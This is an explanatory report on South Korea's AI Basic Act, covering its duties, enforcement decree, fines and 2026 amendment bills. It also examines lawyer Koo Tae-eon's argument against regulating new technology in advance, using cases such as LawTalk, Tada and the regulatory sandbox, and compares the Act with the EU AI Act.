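# Koo Tae-eon on AI regulation and South Korea's AI Basic Act

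## Who is Koo Tae-eon, and what does the AI Basic Act require?

Koo Tae-eon (구태언) is a South Korean technology lawyer and former cybercrime prosecutor. He wrote *The Future Cannot Be Regulated* (미래는 규제할 수 없다), a book against regulating new technology in advance, and has led the technology team at Lin (법무법인 린), a Seoul law firm. South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, took effect on 22 January 2026. According to *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a client note on the bill's passage by the law firm Shin & Kim, only the European Union had such a law before.

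The Act regulates AI in advance. Companies must inform users, label what their systems produce and plan for risks, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Koo's view of the Act is of interest partly because his book opposes this kind of regulation, and partly because he investigated computer crime for the state and then spent years advising companies that must comply with technology law.

### Koo's career

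Most of the following details about Koo's career come from an April 2023 profile in Asia Business Daily, *Lin TMT Team "Providing Customized Close Solutions for Complex IT Technology and Regulations"*. Koo belonged to the 24th class of the Judicial Research and Training Institute, the state school that then trained South Korea's judges, prosecutors and lawyers. As a prosecutor in the Computer Investigation Division, he specialised in cybercrime. In 2006 he was at Kim & Chang, the country's largest law firm, where he handled information technology, intellectual property and digital forensics (recovering evidence from computers and phones).

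In 2012 he founded Tek & Law (테크앤로), a small specialist law firm for companies in financial technology, digital health, e-commerce and e-sports. Besides legal advice, it sold what the newspaper calls "regulatory innovation consulting".

By April 2023 Koo was head of the technology, media and telecommunications team at Lin, a group of more than 30 legal specialists. The profile gives no date for the move, but it cannot have been before 2017, when Lin opened, according to the firm's own entry in Chambers and Partners' *Lin LLC*. Best Lawyers' *Taeeon Koo*, an undated directory page, still lists him at Tek & Law and is probably out of date. The directory has listed him for telecommunications law since 2008. Neither the newspaper nor the directory mentions a role on a government committee or in an industry body, and the 2023 profile is too old to show what he does today.

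His clients matter for how one reads his views on policy. Koo told the newspaper that the team serves everyone from large IT companies to small startups. It has advised on the rules for electric scooters, large leaks of personal data, internal controls at cryptocurrency exchanges and coin offerings abroad. This work shows him how old rules can hinder new products, but his fees also come from people who would like fewer rules. Lawyers also benefit from new regulation, because companies pay them for help complying. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), for example, is a guide to the Act for clients that ends with an invitation to a series of compliance seminars.

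### How the Act came about, and what the decree does

The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024. It merged 19 bills. By Shin & Kim's count, five came from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from members of both. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, and companies then had a year to prepare.

Much of the Act supports AI development rather than restricting anyone. When the bill passed, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024) described a law that sets up national bodies for AI, supports research, training data and data centres, and lays a foundation of "trust" for the riskier systems. In the article headings published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), 17 of the amended Act's 46 articles make up the chapter on developing the technology and fostering the industry, while six, Articles 31 to 36, contain the duties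 on companies.

Those six articles leave many details open, as Korean statutes usually do. The government fills them in through an enforcement decree (시행령), which it can issue without a new vote in the Assembly. The decree sets the computing threshold for very large models, the size at which a foreign company needs a local agent, and the exceptions to the labelling rules. Ministry notices sit below the decree, and guidelines with worked cases sit below the notices. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* described this arrangement while the documents were still drafts.

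So a company that reads only the statute will not know exactly what it has to do, and the ministry has some room to make the law lighter or heavier after its passage, which it has used. A law review article, *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (2026), devotes a part to how the ministry "recalibrated" the Act through rulemaking as controversy mounted. The government promulgated the decree on 21 January 2026, one day before both it and the Act took effect.

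### Who has duties under the Act

The duties fall on "AI business operators". The term covers organisations and individuals that develop and supply AI, or that offer a product or service built on AI someone else developed. Shin & Kim give the example of Wrtn Technologies, a Korean company whose writing service runs on AI models, as an operator. A YouTuber who makes videos with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, is a user, and users have no duties under the Act.

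A company can have more than one role under the Act. A lender that builds its own generative model and uses it to offer loan screening is both a developer and a service provider, and it must meet the duties for both generative and high-impact AI. Article 4 also extends the Act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea.

The Act's distinction between operators and users has an odd result in hiring. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants is plainly an operator, while the employer that buys the software and receives the rankings appears to be a user under the same definitions. The applicant, whose prospects are at stake, is not a customer of either. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, Article 3 does give people in the applicant's position a right to ask for a clear explanation of how an AI system reached its result, but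 only as far as is technically and reasonably feasible.

### High-impact AI

The heaviest everyday duties attach to "high-impact AI". A system must meet two conditions to fall into this category. It must have the potential to affect human life, safety or fundamental rights significantly, and somebody must use it in one of the areas that Article 2 lists. In the English translation of the original statute, CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the areas are:

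- energy supply
- the production of drinking water
- the provision of health care
- medical devices, including digital ones
- nuclear materials and facilities
- the analysis of faces, fingerprints and other biometric data for criminal investigations or arrests
- judgments with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments
- the main operations of transport vehicles, facilities and systems
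- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checks on who qualifies for a service
- the assessment of pupils from early childhood to secondary school

The government can add further areas by decree. Whether a system falls into the category depends on its use, so a bank's modest scoring model may well qualify even though a very capable chatbot with no role in any of these areas does not.

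Article 33 requires a company to review before launch whether its product is high-impact. If the company is still unsure, it can send the ministry a description of the service with supporting documents and ask for a ruling. Asia Business Daily's *Generative and High-Impact AI Must Be Clearly Labeled as 'AI'* reported that the draft decree of November 2025 gave the ministry 30 days to reply, and the draft guidelines that Baker Botts described let it consult a committee of experts. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government page for exporters, the main change is that companies now have to deal with AI governance when they enter the market, not after they launch.

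If the hiring software counts as high-impact AI, the company must tell users in advance that the product runs on such AI, under Article 31. Under Article 34, it must set up and run a risk management plan, a way to explain the system's results and a plan to protect users, and it must have people supervise the system. According to Shin & Kim's account of the Act as passed, the explanation includes an overview of the training data. The company must also document these measures and keep the documents for five years.

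According to Shin & Kim, the operator must post some of this at its premises or on its website, including the main points of the risk plan and of the explanation method, the user protection plan, and the name and contact details of the person who supervises the system. It can leave out trade secrets. Naming a supervisor looks like a small requirement, but companies notice it because an employee has to agree to be named.

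Article 35 adds, in much softer terms, that operators must "endeavor" (in Shin & Kim's translation) to assess the product's effects on people's fundamental rights. The incentive is commercial, since public bodies must give priority to high-impact products that have been assessed. This may amount to a requirement for companies that sell to the government, but it is close to advice for other companies.

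### Generative AI

Generative AI means systems that produce text, sound, images and similar output by imitating the data they learned from. The rules for generative AI will apply to far more companies than those for high-impact AI, and the duties are simpler.

An operator must tell users beforehand that the product runs on generative AI. It can do so in the contract, the manual or the terms of use, on the screen, or by a posted notice. It must also mark the output as AI-generated. For ordinary output, the decree allows either a mark people can perceive or one only machines can read, such as a hidden watermark. An operator that uses a machine-readable mark must also give users a text or voice message, according to the Korean news site Digital Today.

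Deepfakes, meaning artificial sound, images or video that people could mistake for the real thing, fall under a stricter rule. They need a label that users can clearly recognise, so a hidden watermark is not enough. If the work is artistic or creative, the operator may place the label so that it does not spoil the viewer's enjoyment.

Shin & Kim note that an operator can skip some or all of the notices and labels if the use of AI is already obvious, for instance from the product's name or on-screen text, or if the operator uses the system only for internal work.

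### Very large models and foreign companies

Article 32 covers a small number of very large models, whatever their purpose. It applies to a model only if its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations in total, it uses the most advanced technology, and it could have broad and serious effects on people's fundamental rights. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and 10^26 is a hundred trillion trillion. The decree sets the compute threshold, so the government can raise it as training runs grow.

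The developer of such a model must identify, assess and reduce risks over the model's whole life, build a system for managing them, and submit the results to the science minister. The test about fundamental rights is harder to check than the computing figure, which is easy to verify from a developer's records. A developer above the computing threshold could still argue that its model does not meet the rights test and that it therefore has no duties under this article.

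Foreign operators with no address or office in South Korea may also have to appoint a domestic agent, who files these safety reports and handles requests for a ruling on high-impact status. According to Shin & Kim, the decree requires an agent if the company's revenue in the previous year reached 1 trillion won, if its revenue from AI services reached 10 billion won, or if its AI products averaged at least a million Korean users a day over the last three months of that year. A smaller foreign company also needs an agent once it has paid a fine for defying an order under the Act.

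### Fines and the grace period

The largest administrative fine under the Act is 30 million won, very roughly 20,000 US dollars. DLA Piper lists three failures that can lead to it: not telling users in advance about high-impact or generative AI, not appointing a domestic agent, and not obeying an order from the minister.

A company that omits a label or a risk plan is therefore fined only if it ignores an order from the minister to stop or correct what it is doing. The ministry can investigate after a complaint or when it learns of a possible violation some other way. DLA Piper's list of provisions that the ministry can enforce through these investigations and orders doesn't include the soft duty to assess effects on rights or the right to an explanation. The Act has no list of forbidden uses of AI, but anything other Korean laws prohibit remains illegal when done with AI.

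These fines are small for large companies. Any foreign company that must appoint an agent because of its total revenue has annual revenue of more than 30,000 times the maximum fine. An order to suspend a service could cost it far more than the fine, and for a startup, compliance work may be a greater burden than either.

The act's duties have been law since 22 January 2026, but most enforcement is on hold. The ministry announced a grace period of at least one year for investigations, orders and fines, which will end in January 2027 at the earliest. Until it ends, the ministry will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as a death or a serious violation of human rights, so a company that ignores its duties is breaking the law but faces little risk of punishment. The ministry also runs a help desk for companies with questions.

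### The amendments of 2026

The Assembly amended the Act on 30 or 31 December 2025, before it took effect (Shin & Kim and DLA Piper differ by a day). Some of the changes applied from 22 January 2026, including a wider mandate for the presidential committee on AI and its new name, the National AI Strategy Committee. The rest needed a revised decree. The ministry published a draft in May, the government promulgated the final version on 20 July, and the remaining amendments took effect on 21 July 2026.

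The amendments are mostly about promotion. Under the draft decree, as described in Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), public bodies must consider AI products first when buying goods and services, and an industry association established under the Act certifies which products count. Universities and companies can set up AI research institutes with the minister's permission. Ministries can request that money from a state-backed venture fund go to AI startups. People whom the Act treats as having difficulty using AI can get help with the cost, and the draft added job seekers, farmers, women returning from career breaks and employees of small companies outside the capital region to that group. None of the draft's main items placed a new duty on AI business operators.

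The amended Act also defines training data, which the original did not. A company that trains a model on personal information or copyrighted work must still comply with the separate laws on each, including the Personal Information Protection Act, South Korea's general law on handling personal data.

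## Why does Koo argue against regulating new technology in advance?

This account of Koo's reasons relies on the title of his book, *The Future Cannot Be Regulated*, and two short public remarks, from 2018 and 2023. The book would be the natural source for more detail, but searches found no publisher's description, review or interview about it, so this report cannot safely give its date, the industries it discusses or the remedy it proposes.

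The earlier remark comes from a promotional country report, Global Media's *Tek & Law* (2018), in which "Ted Koo" describes his firm's work for blockchain, biomedical and financial technology companies. He said regulations for these fields "have yet to be concretely put into place", so people interpret them differently, which creates a lot of risk. He was advertising his services, but the remark is still hard to reconcile with the book's title. He was complaining that the rules were missing or unclear, and a clear rule published early would have helped those clients.

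### What the argument needs

The title can mean that regulating the future is impossible, because the technology will arrive from abroad whatever Korean law provides, or that regulating it is a mistake. The second meaning is the more useful one for policy. A full argument for it needs something like these premises:

1. Lawmakers cannot foresee how people will use a new technology, so early rules rest on guesses.
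2. Wrong guesses are expensive, because they block useful products and let foreign companies get ahead.
3. Wrong rules last, because the businesses that benefit from them defend them.
4. If a new product does cause harm, courts and legislators can deal with it afterwards at an acceptable cost.

It follows that the state should let new technology onto the market and regulate only once it has seen what goes wrong.

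This argument is a reconstruction, and Koo's recorded remarks cover only part of it. In 2023 he said that South Korea was "quite late" in legal technology compared with advanced countries, which fits the second premise. Neither remark addresses the fourth premise, which the conclusion needs, because someone can believe that officials predict badly and that bad rules are hard to remove, and still want a safety test for a new medical device.

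### Positive and negative regulation

Korean debates about regulating new technology are usually about whether the law should use positive or negative regulation. Positive regulation lists what companies may do, and anything not on the list is forbidden or held up. Negative regulation lists what they may not do and allows the rest.

If a road law written before electric scooters existed lists the vehicles that may use the road, a scooter company has to wait until legislators add a category. If the law lists only the vehicles that may not, the company can start immediately, and anyone who thinks scooters are dangerous has to persuade legislators to act. Legislators are slow in both cases, so the first kind of law holds up the company, while the second exposes pedestrians to any danger from scooters in the meantime.

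Sejin Kim argues for the switch in a 2025 report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Kim says positive regulation, together with "shadow regulation" (informal official pressure and guidance), served South Korea well in its manufacturing era, when the country was a "fast follower". Presumably a list of permitted products is easier to write when other countries already make them. In newer markets, Kim argues, the same system holds up a product until the rules are updated, and by then a foreign company may have the users. Kim cites cryptocurrency companies that moved abroad, among other examples, and warns that generative AI could be next.

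Kang, Won and colleagues (2017) made the same complaint in *4차 산업혁명 관련 규제수단 분석 및 발전방향에 관한 정책적 검토*, a conference paper on regulation and the "fourth industrial revolution". They argued that reforms had failed to keep pace with technology and that Korean companies faced heavier rules than their competitors elsewhere. They saw negative regulation and the regulatory sandbox as possible solutions.

A law can be negative in form and still regulate in advance, though people often confuse the debate about form with the one about timing. Under the AI Basic Act, for example, a company needs no permission to launch an image generator, but it has to label the output from the first day. Switching every Korean statute to negative regulation would leave such duties in place, so an opponent of advance regulation needs a separate argument against them.

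### The regulatory sandbox

A regulatory sandbox is a compromise between the two forms. The idea began in UK financial services. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Focusing on the issue of the system coherence in the Legislation for Regulatory Sandbox* describes it as a "safe space" where a business can test a product "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences".

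South Korea's version started in 2019 and gives companies three options. A company can ask the government whether any rule applies to its product. If the existing rules are unclear or don't fit, it can apply for a temporary permit to sell. If a rule forbids the product, the company can apply for an exemption to test it, usually for two years, with limits on the location and number of customers. Officials attach conditions, watch the results and are then supposed to decide whether to change the rule for everyone.

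The South Korean government's white paper on the sandbox (2022) covers six schemes, for fields such as finance, smart cities and information technology. Some of its examples involve new technology, like self-driving cars and drones. Others are ordinary services that had conflicted with old rules or angered neighbours, such as hydrogen filling stations in city centres, online loan comparison and home-sharing for Korean guests.

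According to the white paper, the sandbox brought in 4.8 trillion won of investment over three years, added 150 billion won to sales and created about 6,000 jobs, and satisfaction among companies was around 90%. These are the government's figures for its own programme, and the foreword where they appear does not compare the participating companies with similar ones outside it. Some of the investment would surely have happened without the sandbox.

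A better measure is how often a test changes the law. *What has changed in our daily life in the regulatory sandbox*, a page on a government website about smart cities, reports more than 600 approved cases in the first three years, of which 129, or about one in five, led to an improvement in the rules. Some of the remaining tests were still running, but a company whose exemption ends before the rule changes can no longer serve its customers.

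A consistent opponent of advance regulation should have mixed feelings about the sandbox. It gets products to customers sooner, but a start-up still needs officials' permission before it sells anything, and to get it must apply, explain its business and accept their conditions.

### The LawTalk dispute

Koo's 2023 remark was about LawTalk (로톡), a website where people look for a lawyer. Its operator, Law&Company, sells advertising space to lawyers and offers online consultations and a case-law search engine.

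The dispute was about Article 34 of the Attorney-at-Law Act, an old rule that forbids anyone to take money for introducing a client to a particular lawyer. The rule most obviously applies to brokers who hang around hospitals and police stations. A website that shows users a list of lawyers who have paid to appear is harder to classify, because selling advertising, as a newspaper does, is legal, while introducing clients for money is a crime.

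Each side used a term for the platforms that implied its view of whether they were legal. The Seoul Bar Association called a press briefing in August 2021 on "lawyer introduction platforms", as Choi reported in *What Is the Future of the Conflict Between Lotoc and Lawyer Associations?* (2021) ("Lotoc" is the newspaper's machine translation of LawTalk). Two months later, the justice minister, Park Beom-kye, told a meeting of start-ups that his ministry firmly held that "advertising-type" platforms like LawTalk did not break the Act, according to the legal newspaper 한국법률일보.

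The dispute continued after the minister's opinion because the Korean Bar Association can discipline its own members. In May 2021 the association had changed its advertising rules to keep lawyers off such platforms. This was an effective way to attack LawTalk without suing it, since the company has nothing to sell if lawyers are afraid to join. Jung Jae-sung, a co-founder, said in The Asia Business Daily's *Rotok Co-founder* (2021) that a constitutional appeal or a complaint to the Fair Trade Commission was the best a start-up could do. He also warned that if established interests eliminated his company, the country would come to depend on foreign legal technology.

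The Constitutional Court struck down part of the bar's new rules in May 2022, but the bar went on to discipline lawyers for advertising on the site. The lawyers filed objections in December 2022, and on 26 September 2023 a disciplinary committee at the Ministry of Justice cancelled the penalties of all 123, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *Legal Tech Market Opens Up* (2023). By then the conflict had lasted more than eight years, according to *Still wrestling with K-regulations* (2023) by Suh, a JoongAng Ilbo editorial writer. Suh blamed the selfishness of business organisations and a government that avoided taking sides.

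Koo gave a congratulatory speech at a legal technology forum in Seoul three weeks after the decision. The Asia Business Daily (2023) quotes him as saying that the ministry had "settled" the legal issues. He said the industry, still in its early stages, would lead a "normalization of legal consumption" and make the legal market comparable in size to the medical one. He offered no figures for this.

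Koo also had a stake in the issue, because he represented legal technology start-ups. Kim Cheol-hyun, in *Korea Startup Forum Launches 'Legal Tech Industry Council'* (2020), reported that a group of 20 such start-ups had elected Koo as one of its two chairmen, and that his firm, Tek & Law, was a member. He still held the post when he gave the speech. The justice ministry, which had no such stake, reached the same view of LawTalk, so Koo's role in the industry doesn't make him wrong about it.

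But LawTalk is a poor example of the harm done by regulating new technology in advance, because nobody wrote Article 34 with websites in mind. The company's trouble came from a vague old statute and a professional body whose members stood to lose business, and it lasted for years because no authority would settle what the statute meant. Koo described this problem in 2018.

The ministry eventually addressed the problem with more regulation. In May 2025 it published guidelines in 20 articles for lawyer search services, which had until then operated in a "regulatory vacuum", according to Financial News' *'Public Official Connections' Prohibited* (2025). The guidelines bar the services from promoting a lawyer's connections with public officials. The issues were evidently less settled in 2023 than Koo had thought. Start-ups entering this market can now read the rules before they spend any money.

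### Would start-ups do better if regulation came later?

Research on Korean start-ups offers a plausible mechanism for Koo's argument. Kim Yujin's *규제방식이 창업기업의 진입 및 혁신에 미치는 영향* (2022) reviews how the form of regulation affects market entry and innovation, and describes two rival theories. In the public interest theory, the state regulates because some businesses would otherwise harm the public, so an entry rule keeps out bad products. In the public choice theory, regulation results from a trade between policymakers and organised interest groups, and an entry rule keeps out competitors.

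The bar's campaign against LawTalk looks much more like the second. But Kim relies on earlier studies and the Korean debate, which can't be used to work out how many more companies would have entered a market under negative regulation. That would require comparing similar industries under the two kinds of law, or the same industry before and after a switch. The famous disputes can't replace such a comparison, because they drew attention only after going badly.

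Those disputes also raise a problem for the idea that later regulation is easier on new companies. Tada let customers call a van with a driver through an app, and it operated under the law on rental cars. According to Cho's *Court Rules "Legal Rental Cars"* (2020), a court found the service lawful, but the National Assembly then amended the transport law, which turned Tada into what the headline calls an "illegal call taxi". No comment by Koo on the case turned up. Much the same had happened to Uber earlier. Prosecutors indicted it for illegal passenger transport and the Assembly passed a law against its operations, according to *In Step with the Era of Industrial Convergence, Paradigm Shift Needed* (2022), an Asia Business Daily article that uses Uber's case to argue for regulation after the fact.

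I think the example supports the opposite conclusion. The Assembly acted against both companies after they had launched, when it could see what they did and whom they upset. Waiting gave the taxi industry time to organise. If the third premise is right and established businesses bend the rules in their favour, they can do so after a launch as well as before it, and by then investors have more to lose.

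### Harms that compensation cannot repair

The fourth premise, that the law can deal with harm afterwards, is the weakest. Like the reformers, Park (2020), in *Directions towards the Improvement of Regulatory Legislation on New Technologies and Industries*, wants legislators to revise unreasonable statutes that obstruct new industries and to give companies immunity from them. But he also points out that new technologies create new risks, and holds that matters of great impact need legislation.

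Liability after the event works when the victim knows who caused the harm, the company can pay, and money makes up for the loss. These conditions mostly hold for LawTalk, since a client who picks a bad lawyer from a website soon knows it and can complain, sue or hire another one. They hold less well for leaks of personal data, on which Koo's own team has advised. Nobody can take back the leaked data, and someone defrauded two years later may never learn which leak was responsible. A job applicant rejected by a faulty program may not know that the company used one.

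Ability to pay matters most with start-ups. Suppose a company has assets of 1 billion won, and its product has a 1% chance each year of causing 100 billion won of damage. The expected damage is 1 billion won a year, but the company's own expected loss is only 10 million won, because it cannot lose more than it has. A safety measure that removed the danger for 50 million won a year would prevent expected damage worth twenty times its cost, but a company that considered only its own finances would reject it. Higher damages would not change that decision, because the company already could not pay the full amount.

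Koo does not appear to have replied to this objection either. He could answer that it justifies advance rules only for products that can do very large or permanent harm, and that lawyer directories and loan comparison sites should be free to launch. That position would be reasonable, but much narrower than the claim in his title. He could also point to the sandbox, which requires companies to take out liability insurance before a test so that anyone who gets hurt can be compensated. This addresses the problem of start-ups that can't pay damages, but the insurance requirement is itself an advance rule.

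## What has Koo said about the AI Basic Act and about data for training AI?

Searches found no statement by Koo on the AI Basic Act, its enforcement decree or the data used to train AI. However, they covered little of the Korean-language press, where a lawyer in his position would normally publish, so he may well have written about all three. Two Asia Business Daily reports on closely related events, a June 2023 seminar on AI and data and a September 2024 hearing on the AI bills, do not mention him.

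The title of his book doesn't reliably show what he would say about the Act, since much of the Act promotes the industry. Several people who share his distrust of early regulation have argued about the Act in public, but their objections are not evidence that he has the same ones.

### The debate before the Act passed

Asia Business Daily's *South Korea Competing Globally in AI, European-Style Regulations Not Suitable* covers the 2023 seminar, which a trade association of internet companies and a Korea University research centre hosted. Park Hee-jun, an engineering professor at Yonsei University, said Europe keeps writing rules because its platform and data companies are weak and need protection. Park thought South Korea had competitive companies and should copy the American approach of almost no rules. Much of this was about a proposed law on online platforms, since no general AI law existed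 yet.

Kim Jik-dong, an official at South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, made a commercial argument for the other side. Kim said that training a very large model takes so much time and money that a company is better off preparing in advance than having to undo its work later. Kim's example was Iruda, a chatbot that the Korean start-up Scatter Lab launched in December 2020 and withdrew within three weeks. Scatter Lab had trained it on private messages people had uploaded to its other apps, and in April 2021 the commission fined the company 103.3 million won.

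Iruda is a difficult case for the view that new technology should come first and regulation second. A company can change a label quickly, but if it learns after training that it had no right to the data, it may have to retrain the model.

The Assembly's science committee heard similar disagreements in September 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Special Measures Needed Such as Personal Data Regulation Sandbox*. Bae Kyung-hoon, then head of LG AI Research, wanted a law that promotes AI and regulates its misuse rather than the technology itself. Yoo Seung-ik, a research professor at Handong University, thought the bills regulated too little. He wanted the law to specify who had to comply, what they had to do, and where people could complain if AI harmed them. He also pointed out that the National Human Rights Commission had recommended an independent supervisor.

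The final Act meets the first two of Yoo's demands reasonably well, because it defines AI business operators and lists their duties. It does not create an independent supervisor, and the science ministry enforces it. Kim Kyung-man, the ministry official in charge of AI policy, said in 2025 that more than 90% of the ministry's work was to support promotion.

### Is the Act too broad?

Kim Kyung-man was speaking at a discussion that Startup Alliance, a start-up support organisation, held before the Act took effect. Park Sang-cheol, a law professor at Seoul National University, asked there for a three-year delay to the Act's regulatory provisions, according to Venture Square's *Startup Alliance Holds Discussion on 'AI Era'*. Park said the Act "directly follows the EU-style horizontal regulation", meaning one set of rules for AI in every industry, and he wanted to use the delay to rewrite the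 provisions to suit each context. He complained that all generative AI faces the same labelling duty, that "high-impact AI" is vague, and that the standard for very large models does not match the technology.

Others at the event agreed more with the description of the problem than with the proposed solution. Jeon Seong-min, a business professor at Gachon University, called a three-year delay a stopgap, since South Korea would still be weak in models, cloud services and app stores. Lim Jeong-geun, head of the company BHSN, wanted self-regulation, along with a central body to settle cases where ministries interpret the rules differently.

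In *통합적 접근의 명암*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Sejin Kim and Hodan Omaar (2025) praise the Act's support for data infrastructure, industrial clusters and training. They object to its broad definition of AI and its process-based duties. They argue that computing thresholds, labels and reports on high-impact systems create paperwork without making companies much more accountable for results.

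Park's complaint about vagueness is partly right. Article 2 lists the areas where AI can count as high-impact, so a company making video-game characters can see that it is outside them. But a company in one of those areas still has to judge whether its system's effect is "significant". The ministry had draft guidelines on this by autumn 2025, which the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee reviewed in its *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025). The final guidelines came out only the day before the Act took effect, according to Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?* (2026).

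That article also describes a start-up employee who had 420 pages of subordinate rules and guidelines to read and could do almost nothing else. Start-ups were reluctant to hand over internal documents and technical material to get an answer from the ministry's help desk, which made it less useful. Jung Joo-yeon of Startup Alliance said companies were increasingly treating their products as high-impact from the development stage as a precaution. This would burden companies even if the ministry never fined anyone, but Jung gave no figures for it.

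The most quoted number in this debate comes from a December 2025 Startup Alliance survey, which found that only 2% of AI start-ups were preparing a response plan. Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the World's First AI Framework Act* (2026) gives the sample as 101 companies, so 2% is two companies. Another 48.5% did not know the details of the law, and the same share knew of it but had not responded adequately. The survey is good evidence that start-ups weren't ready, but little evidence about whether the duties are too heavy, since nearly half of the companies did not know what they were.

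All this is consistent with Koo's 2018 complaint about missing and unclear rules. The start-ups wanted clear answers earlier, but they had to guess because the ministry issued its guidelines late.

### Is it too weak?

Some also disagree that the Act copies Europe. In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, an article on AI in social security, Yang Seung-yeop (2025) finds that the Act mixes a European model that stresses basic rights with an American one that promotes industry, and that it leans towards industry.

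The government says this leaning is deliberate. Jung Woo-joo, a member of the presidential AI committee, told KoreaTechDesk in 2026 that the main question in drafting was when and where regulation should apply, and that the hardest trade-off was between safety and "not stifling innovation". Hwang Jeong-ah, a Democratic Party legislator who hosted two of the Startup Alliance events, said the government was trying to keep regulation to the minimum necessary and would improve the law after it took effect. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), a legal guide for companies, covers the Act's design under the heading "Minimal Enforcement and Administrative Grace Periods".

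Light penalties make sense for a new law with late guidelines, because companies will make honest mistakes. But penalties were not start-ups' main complaint. Even with lower fines, companies still face 420 pages and uncertainty about whether their products are high-impact. Lower fines also remove some of the pressure on companies to comply, which is a concern for those like Yoo who worry about people harmed by AI.

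### What legislators took up

Legislators introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*. By 7 August two were open for public comment and the other seven were with the Assembly's science committee. The main ones were:

| Sponsor | Proposed change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Woo-young, Democratic Party | No label if AI only helped with simple editing, such as colour correction or making a background | Fewer duties |
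| Ahn Cheol-soo, People Power Party | Developers add machine-readable marks, and companies that build services on their models add marks people can recognise | Clearer duties |
| Lee Hoon-ki, Democratic Party | The Act states that companies may train AI on non-personal data | More legal certainty |
| Kim Hyun, Democratic Party | Operators limit in advance what an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks in other software) may do, and manage the security risks | New duties |
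| Kim Sung-won, People Power Party | The state can designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety | New state powers |
| Jeon Jong-deok, Progressive Party | AI that strongly affects job placement, task allocation or personnel management counts as high-impact | More systems covered |
| Chae Hyun-il, Democratic Party | Public bodies review security before using AI and control its access to their systems | Duties on public bodies |

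Another bill adds children and teenagers to the groups whom the Act treats as vulnerable to AI.

Lawmakers clearly listened to the industry's complaints about labels. At the January roundtable, Jung Ji-eun, head of the company KODIT, said it was very hard to tell an edited work from a generated one, and Kim Woo-young's bill exempts simple editing from the labelling duty. Lee Ho-young, head of the comics company Toonsquare, complained that the line between users, service providers and developers was unclear, which Ahn Cheol-soo's bill partly addresses.

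No bill in the table narrows the definition of high-impact AI or delays the regulatory provisions for three years, and Jeon's bill would widen the definition. Legislators from both large parties proposed new controls, mostly for security. After half a year under the Act, the Assembly was considering lighter rules for labels and stricter rules for powerful models and agents.

The industry was still raising the subject in September, when Startup Alliance included AI regulation among 12 issues for the Assembly's annual audit of the government, as Money Today's *From AI to entrepreneurial second chances* (2026) reports. On 6 November Ha Jung-woo, the standing vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, promised to set a direction, centred on the Act, for ministries to follow when they write or amend their own laws. He wanted companies to be able to predict the rules, according to ETNews's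 *AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화* (2026). His promise is close to what Lim asked for in 2025, but it covers future legislation and doesn't settle how ministries interpret existing rules.

### A hiring start-up in South Korea and the EU

Suppose a start-up in Seoul rents a language model from another company, builds a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells it to employers in South Korea and Germany. Under the Korean Act, the start-up is an operator even though it did not train the model, and the heavier duties apply if its tool counts as high-impact AI.

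Lee Kwang-wook, a lawyer at Yoon & Yang, expects in the column *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026) that the practical questions will be whether the company can trace the grounds for a ranking, whether the tool is biased against some group, and whether a person can supervise it properly.

The EU's AI Act treats recruitment tools as "high-risk" and imposes more duties. The start-up would have to manage risks, check the quality of its data, write detailed technical documentation, keep logs, design the tool so that people can oversee it, and test its accuracy. Before selling the tool, it would have to complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the product meets these requirements. For hiring tools, the company can do this itself.

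| | South Korea | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties start | 22 January 2026 | December 2027 |
| Fines possible from | January 2027 at the earliest | December 2027 |
| Maximum fine for a start-up | 30 million won | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is lower |

Lee explains that the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws, delayed the rules for hiring and credit-scoring systems until December 2027. The EU's transparency duties were not delayed and have applied since 2 August 2026, so if the tool talks to applicants through a chatbot, the start-up must already make clear that it is a machine.

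The EU and Korean maximum fines differ less for very small companies than for large ones. Article 99 of the EU's Act caps a small company's fine at the lower of 3% of annual turnover and €15 million. If the start-up has annual turnover of 1 billion won, its EU maximum is 30 million won, the same as the Korean maximum. At 5 billion won, the EU maximum is 150 million won, five times as much. A large company faces the higher of the two EU limits, which is at least €15 million and several hundred times the Korean maximum.

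The employer's position differs more. A Korean employer that buys the tool is probably just a user, with no duties under the Korean Act. In the EU, the employer is a "deployer" and must tell applicants that it is using the tool and assign someone to oversee it.

Korean applicants do have some protection under another law, the amended Personal Information Protection Act, which lets people object to significant automated decisions about them and ask for an explanation (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *South Korea Trends and Developments*). The right to object covers fully automated decisions, so it may not help an applicant if a recruiter looks at the ranking and makes the final choice.

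I found no statement of Koo's view on the EU model, so this comparison can only test what Park Sang-cheol and others said about it. They were right that South Korea's rules would apply first. Its start-ups had legal duties almost two years before European ones, and could face fines about eleven months earlier. But the claim that the Act copies the EU's is too strong, because the Korean Act has no conformity assessment, places few or no duties on the employer and sets much smaller fines for most companies.

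### When a company may train AI on personal data

The Personal Information Protection Act determines whether the start-up may improve its tool by training it on old job applications, and provides a few possible ways to do so legally.

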